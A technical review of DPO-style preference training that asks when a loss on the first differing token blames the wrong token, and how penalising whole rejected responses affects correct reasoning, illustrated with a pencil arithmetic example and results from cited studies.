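With the threshold at 0.5, the pairs that branched did so at the first step 57 percent of the time on SciBench (quantitative science problems), 45 percent on MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice academic questions) and 35 percent on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need common sense). Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the SciBench figure from 45 to 70 percent, so the exact percentages mean little. Sun and colleagues interpret only the order of the three benchmarks, which stays the same at every threshold. Correct solutions to quantitative problems often differ at the setup, where the solver chooses a formula or an approach.

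The two responses in every pair in this analysis are in different languages, which adds differences between them. As a control, the team reworded questions in English and compared the English solutions to the two versions. For 272 of 337 questions, these were more alike than solutions in different languages. But their average similarity was only 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is roughly the similarity between a sentence and its paraphrase. So correct solutions also differ considerably within one language, although the branch points come only from the cross-language pairs.

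Harmless differences in wording also affect the score. The least similar step was usually the last one, where both solutions state the same answer. Some measured branch points must therefore reflect differences in wording rather than method.

Sun and colleagues also found that two solutions with the same wrong answer were less similar to each other than two with the right answer, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared problems of equal difficulty. They had only 225 pairs with a shared wrong answer, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, an early or large difference between two solutions is weak evidence that either contains an error.

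### Early choices that change the outcome

Some early tokens do matter a great deal. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, write solutions to mathematics problems. At each position they measured how far it disagreed with Qwen3-8B, a larger model that reasons at length:

$$s_t = -\sum_{y} p_b(y \mid x_t)\,\log p_r(y \mid x_t)$$

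Here $x_t$ is the text so far, and $p_b$ and $p_r$ are the next-token probabilities of the small and the large model. The score is high when tokens that are likely under the small model are unlikely under the large one. The top 1 percent of scores were most common about 5 percent of the way into the response, and their frequency fell to nearly the average by 20 percent.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues interpret these peaks as planning decisions. They sorted tokens with a keyword list, and planning words made up 14 percent of the classifiable tokens at the peaks, compared with 2 percent overall. But the list contains "first", "let", "so" and "what". In the running example, the list would label "First" as planning and miss "Per", the only opening that affects the outcome.

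The score is higher where the small model is uncertain, even if the two models agree, because it adds the small model's uncertainty to the actual mismatch between them. It is 0.69 when both models give "First" and "Let's" a probability of one half each, although they agree perfectly, and zero when both are certain of the same token. A response can begin in many ways, so this uncertainty may explain part of the early cluster.

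The intervention experiment is stronger evidence because it shows the effect of changing tokens. The small model wrote the solution, and the large model supplied individual tokens at selected positions. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens from the large model | Accuracy | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| About 4%, at the largest disagreements | 29.1% | 61.4% |
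| 25%, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25%, all at the start | 25.7% | 58.4% |

Replacing a few well-chosen tokens more than doubled the accuracy. Replacing the start of the response worked about as well as replacing random tokens, and it gave lower accuracy than the targeted method with six times as many replacements. An early position is therefore not enough to make a token important.

It also matters which models are compared. In the paper's worked example, the small model alone gives boxed answers and then repeats itself endlessly, while the guided solution opens with "Okay, let's try to figure out". For a model without reasoning training, an opening like this may start a careful solution it would not otherwise have attempted. For two models that already reason step by step, such as those in R2R, the same words would probably change nothing. Fu and colleagues also found that their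 system used the large model most at the beginning and end of each thought, wherever in the response the thought occurred. Important choices may therefore recur throughout a long solution, including well after two responses first differ.

### Training on the first part of each response

Experiments that shorten the responses come closer to the question, because they use real preference pairs. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public collection, and cut both responses in each pair to their first 50, 40, 33 or 25 percent. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the shortened pairs with DPO. On the chat prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's length-controlled win rate was 21.5 percent before training and 24.9 percent after training on full responses. It was 25.2 percent after training on the first half of each response,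 24.9 percent with the first 40 percent, 23.5 percent with the first third and 21.1 percent with the first quarter.

Half a response was therefore as useful for training as a whole one, but training on only a quarter gave no benefit. Even a quarter of a response is usually far more text than the single token or step that a divergence-point loss uses. The experiment shows that the later part of these responses is largely redundant for training, but it doesn't show that the first difference provides the training signal.

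The redundancy is probably due largely to chat data. A curt tone, a refusal or an unwanted format shows in the first sentence and often continues to the end, so any long stretch of the response shows why it was rejected. A miscalculation occurs in one place, which a shortened response may leave out. The first half of rejected A, "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36", is entirely correct, but DPO on the shortened pair would still lower its probability. Qi and colleagues use the example of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the rejected response gives the wrong answer in its first sentence, followed by a justification. A response that works towards its answer has no such early sign of error.

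One of their results doesn't fit this explanation neatly. They also trained reward models, which score whole responses, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs with a section on reasoning. When they kept only the first half of each training response, accuracy on that section rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with one training set and from 0.70 to 0.78 with another, but fell from 0.71 to 0.69 with a third. The gains probably arose because the discarded halves contained something that misled the reward model, perhaps in how the responses ended. This is more likely than early text being especially informative about reasoning, because removing text cannot add information about where a solution goes wrong. With pairs that people had written and rated, accuracy was about 0.55 for both full and halved responses, barely better than guessing.

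Newer results are slightly less favourable to truncation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, tried to make DPO cheaper by leaving out parts of the computation. In one variant, each response keeps a random opening portion of between 50 and 100 percent. Their loss divides by the length kept, which adds further weight to early tokens. For a response of length $T$, the average weight of a token at fraction $u$ of the way through works out as

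$$w(u) = \frac{2\ln 2}{T} \ \text{ for } u \le \tfrac12, \qquad w(u) = \frac{2\ln(1/u)}{T} \ \text{ for } u > \tfrac12$$

The first half of the response therefore gets 69 percent of the weight and the last quarter gets 7 percent. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a collection of human-rated pairs. They measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, two of them in mathematics, and its combined score for open-ended writing.

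| Tokens used in training | Accuracy | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.33 | 49.33 |
| All, different random seed | 58.26 | 47.64 |
| Random opening portion, 50–100% | 58.04 | 47.33 |
| Random opening portion, 25–100% | 58.09 | 47.91 |
| 60% of tokens, at random positions | 58.06 | 48.38 |
| 30% of tokens, at random positions | 57.90 | 47.73 |

Truncation lowered both scores, but changing only the random seed moved the writing score almost as much. The rows for random positions are more informative. Training on a random 60 percent of the tokens gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the opening portion, and even a random 30 percent lowered accuracy by less than half a point. If the useful signal were concentrated in the opening, training on the opening should have done better than training on a random sample. Either the signal runs through the whole response, as tone and style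 would, or scores on these benchmarks barely depend on which tokens are used in training. Both explanations weaken the case for treating the start of a response as special.

### From the divergence point to the first false step

The distance between the divergence point and the first false step is the most important quantity for a divergence-point loss. It is 15 tokens in rejected A and zero in C. No study appears to have measured this distance across a public preference dataset, although a process reward model (a model that scores each step of a solution) could mark the first false steps automatically.

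Existing measures of preference pairs address other properties. *DCRM* (2025), for example, counts the token edits needed to turn one response into the other and combines this with the gap in their probabilities and rewards. A pair scores well if its responses are similar overall but differ a lot in quality. The measure doesn't record where the differences are, so a harmless change at the start and a false number near the end count the same towards the edit distance.

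The nearest evidence concerns errors in single responses. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark each step of 14 models' solutions to 150 problems as valid or invalid. First errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. If two solutions to such a problem part during their first step, as many of the correct pairs in Sun and colleagues' data did, the first error would typically come two to four steps later. That is a rough guess from two unrelated datasets, and Gemini's scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.64). The distance could be much longer for difficult problems, since Yang and colleagues found most first errors after the 50th step.

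## When does a loss on the divergence point blame the wrong token?

A divergence-point loss trains only on the first token where the two responses differ, so it corrects the error if that token is also the first false step. If the false step comes later, the loss blames the wrong token unless the first differing token made the error more likely. A single pair can't show whether it did, but many pairs together can, provided the same model wrote both responses.

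### One token up, one token down

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $c$ is the prompt plus the shared prefix, and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ at that position. Call the chosen response's next token $a$ and the rejected response's next token $b$. Their probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one log-probability from the other. DPO on these two tokens alone has the margin

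$$m = \beta\big[(z_a - z_b) - (z_a^{\text{ref}} - z_b^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

and the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_a} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_b} = +\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = 0 \ \text{ for every other token}$$

Training pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down, with gradients of equal size. The loss doesn't include the logits at later positions, so their gradient is zero. Updates to the shared parameters can still make a later error more or less likely, but the loss doesn't control which.

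The loss treats the label of a whole response as a label for one token. *TokenRatio* (2026) extends this assumption to every step. Its preference model favours the chosen response's next token over the rejected response's, given each response's text so far. In rejected A, the assumption is false at the first word.

### The pencil problem again

For A, the loss raises the probability of "First" and lowers that of "Let's", but it does not lower the false 26. For B, it raises "First" and lowers "Per". This is right even though B contains no error yet, because the success probability drops at "Per". For C, the loss raises "36" and lowers "34", which is the correction a teacher would make.

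The size of each effect depends on how often the model makes the choice. Suppose the imaginary model from the earlier example opens with "First" 45 percent of the time, "Let's" 50 percent and "Per" 5 percent, and that "First" is as good an opening as "Let's". Suppose it also writes 34 for 3 × 12 one time in ten and never recovers, and writes 26 for 36 − 8 one time in six. These numbers match the earlier success probabilities. The table shows how the overall success rate changes when training raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, without affecting other contexts.

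| Pair | Raised | Lowered | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the divergence point | "First" | "Let's" | 0.0 points |
| B, at the divergence point | "First" | "Per" | +0.3 points |
| C, at the divergence point | "36" | "34" | +0.6 points |
| A, at the actual error | "28" | "26" | +0.9 points |

The last row shows the update that a divergence-point loss can't make from pair A. The gain from B is small because the model rarely writes "Per". Never writing it would raise the success rate only from 70 to 72 percent, while never writing 26 would raise it to about 81 percent.

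### What the loss learns from many pairs

In a single pair like A, the loss blames the wrong token, but the same dataset may contain the reverse pair, in which the correct solution opens with "Let's" and the wrong one with "First". The derivation below shows how often each occurs. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

Take two openings, $a$ and $b$, after the same context. The model writes them with probabilities $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$, and they lead to a correct answer with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. A developer draws responses independently from this model and pairs a correct one with a wrong one. Then

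$$\Pr(a \text{ chosen}, b \text{ rejected}) \propto \pi(a)\,p_a \cdot \pi(b)\,(1-p_b)$$

$$\Pr(b \text{ chosen}, a \text{ rejected}) \propto \pi(b)\,p_b \cdot \pi(a)\,(1-p_a)$$

Dividing the first by the second removes $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$. So among pairs that differ in this opening, the odds that $a$ is on the chosen side are

$$\frac{p_a(1-p_b)}{p_b(1-p_a)}$$

An opening is therefore not penalized for being rare. The problem's difficulty doesn't bias the comparison either, because both responses answer the same prompt.

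Let $q$ be the share of differing pairs in which $a$ is on the chosen side. The average loss is $-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(m) = q$. Solving for the logits gives

$$(z_a - z_b) - (z_a^{\text{ref}} - z_b^{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \log\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}\right]$$

With enough pairs and enough steps, training on this loss converges to the difference in log-odds of success, divided by $\beta$. This holds for any number of openings, since each can have its own score. It also holds for any later divergence point, with $p_a$ and $p_b$ measured after the shared prefix.

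| Success after $a$ | Success after $b$ | $a$ chosen, among differing pairs | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 84% | 1.69 |
| 0.72 ("First") | 0.30 ("Per") | 86% | 1.79 |
| 0.72 | 0.70 | 52% | 0.10 |
| 0.72 ("First") | 0.72 ("Let's") | 50% | 0 |

One argument for the divergence-point loss is that it trains a model away from openings that lead to errors without anyone having to find the errors. The loss blames "Let's" in half of the pairs that set it against "First" and rewards it in the other half, so the blame averages to zero and leaves only noise. It blames "Per" in six pairs out of seven, so that blame does not cancel out.

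The factor $1/\beta$ is more worrying because it can make the shift very large. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between 0.70 and 0.30 produces a shift of 17 logits, which multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by more than 20 million. Even the gap between 0.72 and 0.70 multiplies them by 2.6. Most runs presumably stop long before the full shift is reached, so its direction is more informative than its size.

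### Too few pairs, and errors that no pair reaches

The averaging only works with many pairs in the same context, and a preference dataset may contain only one per prompt. With one pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the loss has no finite minimum, so more training keeps lowering the probability of "Let's". Ten pairs are better but can still mislead, because if two openings are equally good, about a third of such samples split 7 to 3 or more unevenly. Telling 0.72 from 0.70 at the usual 95 percent level would take about 1,600 pairs that differ at that point.

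In practice, a model also generalises across prompts. "First" and "Let's" open solutions to thousands of problems, so the noise from individual pairs should largely cancel for those tokens. Averaging helps less when an opening's value depends on the problem. "Per box" would be a good start if the teacher had taken 8 pencils from every box, so it might look harmless when averaged over all problems about boxes. The model would then not learn from the loss why "Per box" fails in this problem.

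A developer can measure how tokens change the probability of success before building pairs, instead of relying on where two responses happen to differ. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for tokens that change this probability by at least 0.2 and uses them as the divergence points of DPO pairs. In its illustration, each estimate comes from 529 completions, for a standard error of about 0.02. The illustration also marks improbable tokens separately, to show that they are often not the ones that affect success.

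In a related remedy from reinforcement learning, *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restarts a response several times from the same text and compares the final rewards. It strengthens the updates to the continuations when the standard deviation of these rewards is above average and weakens them when it is below. The standard deviation is zero if every restart gets the same reward, but it can't isolate the effect of the next token. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability of $V$, it is about $\sqrt{V(1-V)}$ whatever the source of the variation. At the start of the pencil problem that is 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5, although the choice between "First" and "Let's" makes no difference. Most of the variation comes from arithmetic several steps later. This matters less for their method, which credits the whole continuation, than it would for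 a loss on one token.

More pairs won't help if none of them branches at the error. To train directly on the choice between 28 and 26 in A, a divergence-point loss needs two responses that agree on every token up to "36 − 8 =" and then differ. Two independent responses choose the same next token with probability $\sum_v \pi(v \mid c)^2$, and the chance that they remain identical is the product of these probabilities along the way. As a rough estimate, suppose two responses have a 6.8 percent chance of diverging at each token, the rate Fu and colleagues measured between two models in mathematics. Only about one pair in 1,100 would still agree after 100 tokens. Many long solutions make their first error well after that point, so almost every pair would train on an earlier choice. The model would have to learn about the error itself from similar choices near the start of other responses.

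### When the two sides come from different models

The derivation assumed that one model wrote both responses. Suppose instead that the chosen responses come from a model that opens with "First" 90 percent of the time, and the rejected ones from a model that does so 20 percent of the time. Both otherwise open with "Let's", and the opening has no effect on success. Then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of pairs have "First" on the chosen side and "Let's" on the rejected side, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent have the reverse. So "First" is on the chosen side in 97 percent of the pairs whose openings differ.

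Adding more pairs reduces noise but not this bias, because the loss converges on the difference between the two models' habits. That difference can outweigh a real effect in the other direction. For example, if responses that open with "First" succeed with probability 0.3 and those that open with "Let's" succeed with probability 0.7, in both models, then pairing correct chosen responses with wrong rejected ones lowers the odds in favour of "First" from 36 to 6.6. The worse opening is still on the chosen side in 87 percent of the pairs with different openings.

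Plain DPO has the same problem at the first differing token, but it also trains on the rest of both responses. A divergence-point loss trains only on that token. If the difference in openings is harmless, the loss falls as the model learns to prefer one opening over the other, and the model gets no direct training on arithmetic.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs of such a shortcut with plain DPO. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs about harmful requests. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. When the model wrote both responses and a reward model picked the best and worst, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the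 two sides overlapped more.

The six models were less safe after training on the GPT-4o pairs than after training on their own pairs. Their average attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from a jailbreaking test set was 54 percent with the GPT-4o pairs and 14 percent with their own. In a separate experiment, with pairs built from general prompts, the source of the responses made little difference to scores on five general benchmarks.

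However, the safety comparison changes two things at once. In the first case the developers assumed that GPT-4o's response was better, and in the second a reward model checked. When a reward model picked both sides from a pool of eleven models, the average rate was 22 percent, which closes about four fifths of the gap. Better labels may explain much of that improvement, but so may the pool, because any model can appear on either side of a pair and a model's style is then less predictive of the label.

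It is also unclear which cue the models used, and no one has shown that the first differing words were to blame. In a similar setting, with chosen responses from the original dataset, Wang, Chen and colleagues matched the average lengths of the two sides, removed stray formatting, and kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. The attack success rate was 51 percent without these controls, and 49, 60 and 53 percent with them.

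### Wording that predicts the label in real data

The 90 and 20 percent above are invented, but real preference data contain associations of similar strength. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automatic search for surface patterns that predict a label. It has four main steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
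2. Qwen3-32B checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it if it doesn't.
3. The program runs every pattern on the data and tests its association with the label. It uses Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the number of patterns tried.
4. Patterns that pass must pass again on the 30 percent of the data held out for this purpose.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its mathematics section, the odds of being the chosen response were 22.7 times as high for responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" as for those without it. The shorter "step by step" and mismatched parentheses also predicted the chosen side, with odds ratios of 3.75 and 3.34.

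The derivation needs the odds that a phrase is on the chosen side, among randomly matched pairs in which only one response has it. If a fraction $c$ of chosen responses and a fraction $r$ of rejected ones contain the phrase, those odds equal the odds ratio, $c(1-r)/[r(1-c)]$. An odds ratio of 22.7 means the phrase is on the chosen side in 96 percent of such pairs, and 3.75 means 79 percent. On pairs that first differ at the longer phrase, a divergence-point loss would give a training signal almost as lopsided as in the invented example.

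The search looked for the phrase anywhere in a response, so the phrase may not mark the divergence point, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as an opener. The estimate may also rest on very few responses. Of the held-out responses with the phrase, 86 percent were chosen, which could be six out of seven, since the method accepts patterns that occur as few as five times. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, and training sets may differ.

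An association doesn't show that the wording is irrelevant, either. A stock phrase like this may well be the habit of one model. If that model is good at mathematics, the phrase predicts correct answers without causing them, which is the two-model problem again. Or the phrase might lead to more careful work, in which case raising its probability would be right. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether a model trained on these data would rely on the phrase. It might not. In their experiments with text classifiers, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they trained met their criteria for relying on it.

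The risk of blaming the wrong token depends heavily on the kind of data. In the benchmark's safety section, responses that begin with an apology or refusal were associated with the chosen side (odds ratio 15.6). Those opening words carry out the decision that the label is about, so training on them is reasonable. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted the label.

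### What else differs between two models

A preference pair can still be useful when its two responses come from different models. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, with DPO on whole responses to mathematics problems. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, a weak model, while the chosen ones came from a series of stronger models. A judge model rated the reasoning in each response from 1 to 5. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen responses to 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did. The gaps in factual grounding, calculation and overall strategy also widened.

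Changing the stronger model barely affected accuracy in mathematics, but results in science and coding improved as the gap between the stronger and weaker models grew. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. Even unchecked pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that had been checked for correct answers.

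For whole-response DPO, then, a difference between models can carry useful information as well as habits of style. A divergence-point loss would probably miss most of that information, because how well each step follows from the last is a property of the whole solution and is hard to judge from a single opening word. A dataset that works well with plain DPO may therefore be a poor choice for a loss on the first difference. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a loss, so this is an inference.

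To remove the difference between sources, they also had Nemotron-4B write both responses in every pair, on the same 3,500 problems, and varied only which answers were correct. Before this training, the model scored about 71.1 percent in mathematics.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Science score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
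| Wrong | Correct | 56.63% |

In mathematics, all four versions scored between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. The normal pairs did best and the pairs with two wrong answers did worst. Even reversed labels improved the model slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the answer. But that doesn't easily explain the gain from the reversed pairs, unless the wrong solutions happened to be better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from effects that DPO has on this model regardless of which response is labeled as preferred, or from noise, since the four versions differ by only 1.1 points.

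When both responses come from the same model, reversing the labels reverses the log-odds in the derivation, so a divergence-point loss would push the model towards the openings that fail more often. If a benchmark score can still rise after training on reversed pairs, a rise after training on normal pairs doesn't show that the loss blamed the right token.

### When the wording is the fault

The first differing token is the obvious one to penalise when the task is to stop a model from overusing stock phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for fiction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, wrote the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human authors do. A program monitors the model's output and, when a listed phrase appears, goes back to the phrase's first token. That token becomes the rejected one, and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and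 "Freya", become the chosen ones.

Their loss compares logits at that position only. For each alternative $i$, it includes a term that falls as the gap between the alternative's logit and the rejected one grows:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\mu - (z_i - z_{\text{rej}})}\big)$$

The weight on each term shrinks to zero once the gap reaches the target $\mu$. Two other terms keep the logits near their original values, loosely for the compared tokens and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

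These limits seem to matter. "Elara" is always on the rejected side, so $q$ is 1 and a DPO loss on this token would have no finite minimum. Paech and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on the same single-token pairs, stopping both methods at the same accuracy on the pairs. Their own method removed 83 to 92 percent of the unwanted phrases and kept the quality of the writing within 1 percent of the original. DPO removed 80 to 82 percent and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. So a divergence-point loss can do damage even when it blames the right token. (Their method also raises several alternatives at once, where DPO raises one, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.)

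Longer phrases have the same problem as rejected B. To prevent "voice barely above a whisper", the loss lowers the probability of "voice", which is a good word in most sentences. The penalty makes sense only where "voice" usually leads to the cliché, and one sample isn't enough to tell whether it does.

The conditions under which the divergence point is a fair target are therefore as follows.

| Condition | Fair target? | Example |
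|---|---|---|
| The first differing token is the error | Yes | "34" in C, or one wrong label in an otherwise identical record, as in some of the pairs that Fodeh and colleagues build |
| The label is about the wording itself | Yes, if something limits the update | "Elara" in a story |
| Measurements show that the token changes the chance of success | Yes | Tokens that shift it by at least 0.2 |
| One model wrote both sides, the opening affects success, and there are many similar pairs | Yes, on average | "Per" is on the rejected side in six of seven pairs with "First" |
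| One model wrote both sides, the opening has no effect, and there are many similar pairs | No, but the blame averages out | "Let's" against "First" |
| There are only a few pairs per context and little similar data | No | Equally good openings split 7 to 3 or worse in a third of samples of ten |
| Different models wrote the two sides, and their habits differ | No, however many pairs there are | "First" is on the chosen side in 97% of differing pairs |
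| The error comes later, and no pair branches there | No, for correcting that error | "26" in A |

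## What happens to correct reasoning when the whole rejected response is penalised?

Unlike a divergence-point loss, plain DPO lowers the probability of the incorrect 26 in rejected A. But it also lowers the probability of the correct steps, with the same coefficient. Whether the model also loses correct arithmetic depends on how much each token's probability changes under that shared coefficient.

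### Why confident tokens move less

If the model gives a token probability $p$, the softmax formula gives these derivatives for its log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_u} = -\pi(u) \ \text{ for every other token } u$$

Penalising a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit down by $1-p$ and pushes each alternative's logit up by that alternative's current probability. DPO multiplies these pushes by a weight that is the same for every token in the pair. Before that weighting, the downward push is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.7 for one with probability 0.3. The imaginary model from the pencil problem writes 36 for 3 × 12 nine times in ten and 26 for 36 − 8 one time in six, so the correct 36 is pushed down by 0.10 and the false 26 by 0.83.

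The divergence point is an exception. The chosen and rejected tokens there share a softmax, so the two derivatives add up to a push of exactly 1, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. The harmless "Let's" therefore gets a bigger push than the error.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, describe the same protection in reinforcement learning on single responses and argue that it lets training penalize mistakes without erasing basic knowledge of language. Their analysis uses a loss on the probability itself, which adds a factor of $p$, so very unlikely tokens hardly move either. DPO uses log-probabilities and lacks that factor, so at $p = 0.01$ its push is 0.99, compared with about 0.01 in their analysis. The pattern also appears in the gradients of a model's parameters, as well as its logits. *ConfPO*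 (2025) reports that low-confidence tokens tend to have larger log-probability gradients in Mistral 7B and Llama 8B.

The protection depends on how much probability the model assigns to a step, not on whether the step is correct. Going box by box and taking all 8 pencils from one box is correct reasoning, but the model rarely writes this, so a penalty on those steps has nearly full force. An error that the model makes 99 percent of the time gets a push of only 0.01. The problem is probably worse when another model wrote the rejected response, since its correct steps may be worded in ways to which the trained model assigns low probability.

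The protection also weakens as $p$ falls. Each push lowers $p$ and so raises $1-p$, making the next push larger. A correct step that starts at 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, but if its probability falls to 0.5, the push is 0.5. The rejected term has no floor, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Only the pair's common weight slows the process, and that weight shrinks as the margin grows, whichever tokens made it grow. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn of unbounded updates in *Rethinking DPO*, because the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability grows as that probability nears zero. The push on a token's logit never exceeds 1, but it doesn't fade on its own.

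### How the penalty reaches the chosen response

DPO trains a model only to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Cho and colleagues point out that a model can minimize the loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. In practice, the chosen response often becomes less probable during training. Several teams had noticed this before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement and traced it to the model's internal representations.

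Before it predicts a token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. It multiplies $h$ by a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the logits. An update at one position changes those token vectors, and so changes the logits at every other position with a similar $h$. Penalizing token $k'$ of the rejected response changes the log-probability of token $k$ of the chosen one roughly in proportion to

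$$-\,\alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k^+, h_{k'}^-\rangle, \qquad \alpha_{k,k'} = \langle e_k^+ - \pi_k^+,\; e_{k'}^- - \pi_{k'}^- \rangle$$

Here $e$ is a vector with a 1 for the token in the response and 0 elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the model's prediction at that position, so $e - \pi$ is the prediction error. The penalty does the most damage where the model represents the contexts similarly and the prediction errors have similar directions.

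The pencil problem gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the model considers only two tokens at each position and matching positions in the two responses have the same hidden vector.

| Penalized token | Probability | Push on its own logit | α with its counterpart | Effect on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "36", correct in both responses | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.02 | lowers it slightly |
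| A shared correct token that the model is unsure of | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.98 | lowers it strongly |
| "26", where the chosen response has "28" | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.28 | raises it |

For a shared correct token, $\alpha$ is $2(1-p)^2$, which shrinks with the square of $1-p$ as the model becomes more confident, so penalising a token the model is already confident about does little harm to the chosen response. The damage comes from correct steps that the model has not yet mastered, which a developer would most like it to keep.

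Razin and colleagues derived the full version of this sum for training with very small steps, treating hidden vectors as free parameters. The full version also includes a term for how the chosen response's own tokens support each other. They found that the coefficients are mostly positive in practice, set them all to 1, and got a score that predicts how strongly training on a pair lowers the probability of its chosen response. To test the score, they trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on subsets of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. Subsets with higher scores lowered the chosen responses' probability more, and the lowest-scoring ones raised it. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, didn't predict the effect.

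The lost probability must move to other responses, and these can be worse. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. For over 70 percent of the prompts in these experiments, both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

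A divergence-point loss can also lower the probability of the preferred token. When the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer the single token "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, and that of "Yes" rose. The loss pushes the chosen token up, so this couldn't happen if training changed only the logits, but the update also moves the vectors that all tokens share. Discarding pairs with similar responses is an awkward remedy for mathematics, because a pair like C, whose responses are nearly identical apart from the error, is likely to have a high score and is also the pair that identifies the error best.

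### Lowering the penalty on single tokens

The alternative is to keep the pair and penalize only some of the rejected response's tokens. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning without preference pairs. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to one question. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, applying the same coefficient to every token in a response.

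One experiment measured how much a single update on one question changed the log-probability of that question's correct responses. Each question had eight responses, some correct and some wrong, and the model was reset before each update to isolate its effect. For many questions the log-probability barely rose, and for some it fell. Without the penalty on wrong responses, it often rose several times as much. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format.

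Deng and colleagues then scored each token of a wrong response by adding up its influence on every token of every correct response in the group:

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k}^+, h_{k'}^-\rangle$$

Tokens that score above a threshold lose some or all of their penalty. The threshold is a constant times the smallest average influence that any correct response has on the group. One example question is how many primes below 30 are odd. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. Its high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct solution also needs.

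When the penalty was removed from high-scoring tokens, correct responses gained more probability than under plain GRPO on every question tested. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the score picks out tokens that affect this probability. The effect of removing the penalty on accuracy, averaged below over five mathematics benchmarks, is less clear.

| Model | GRPO | With reduced penalties |
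|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 |
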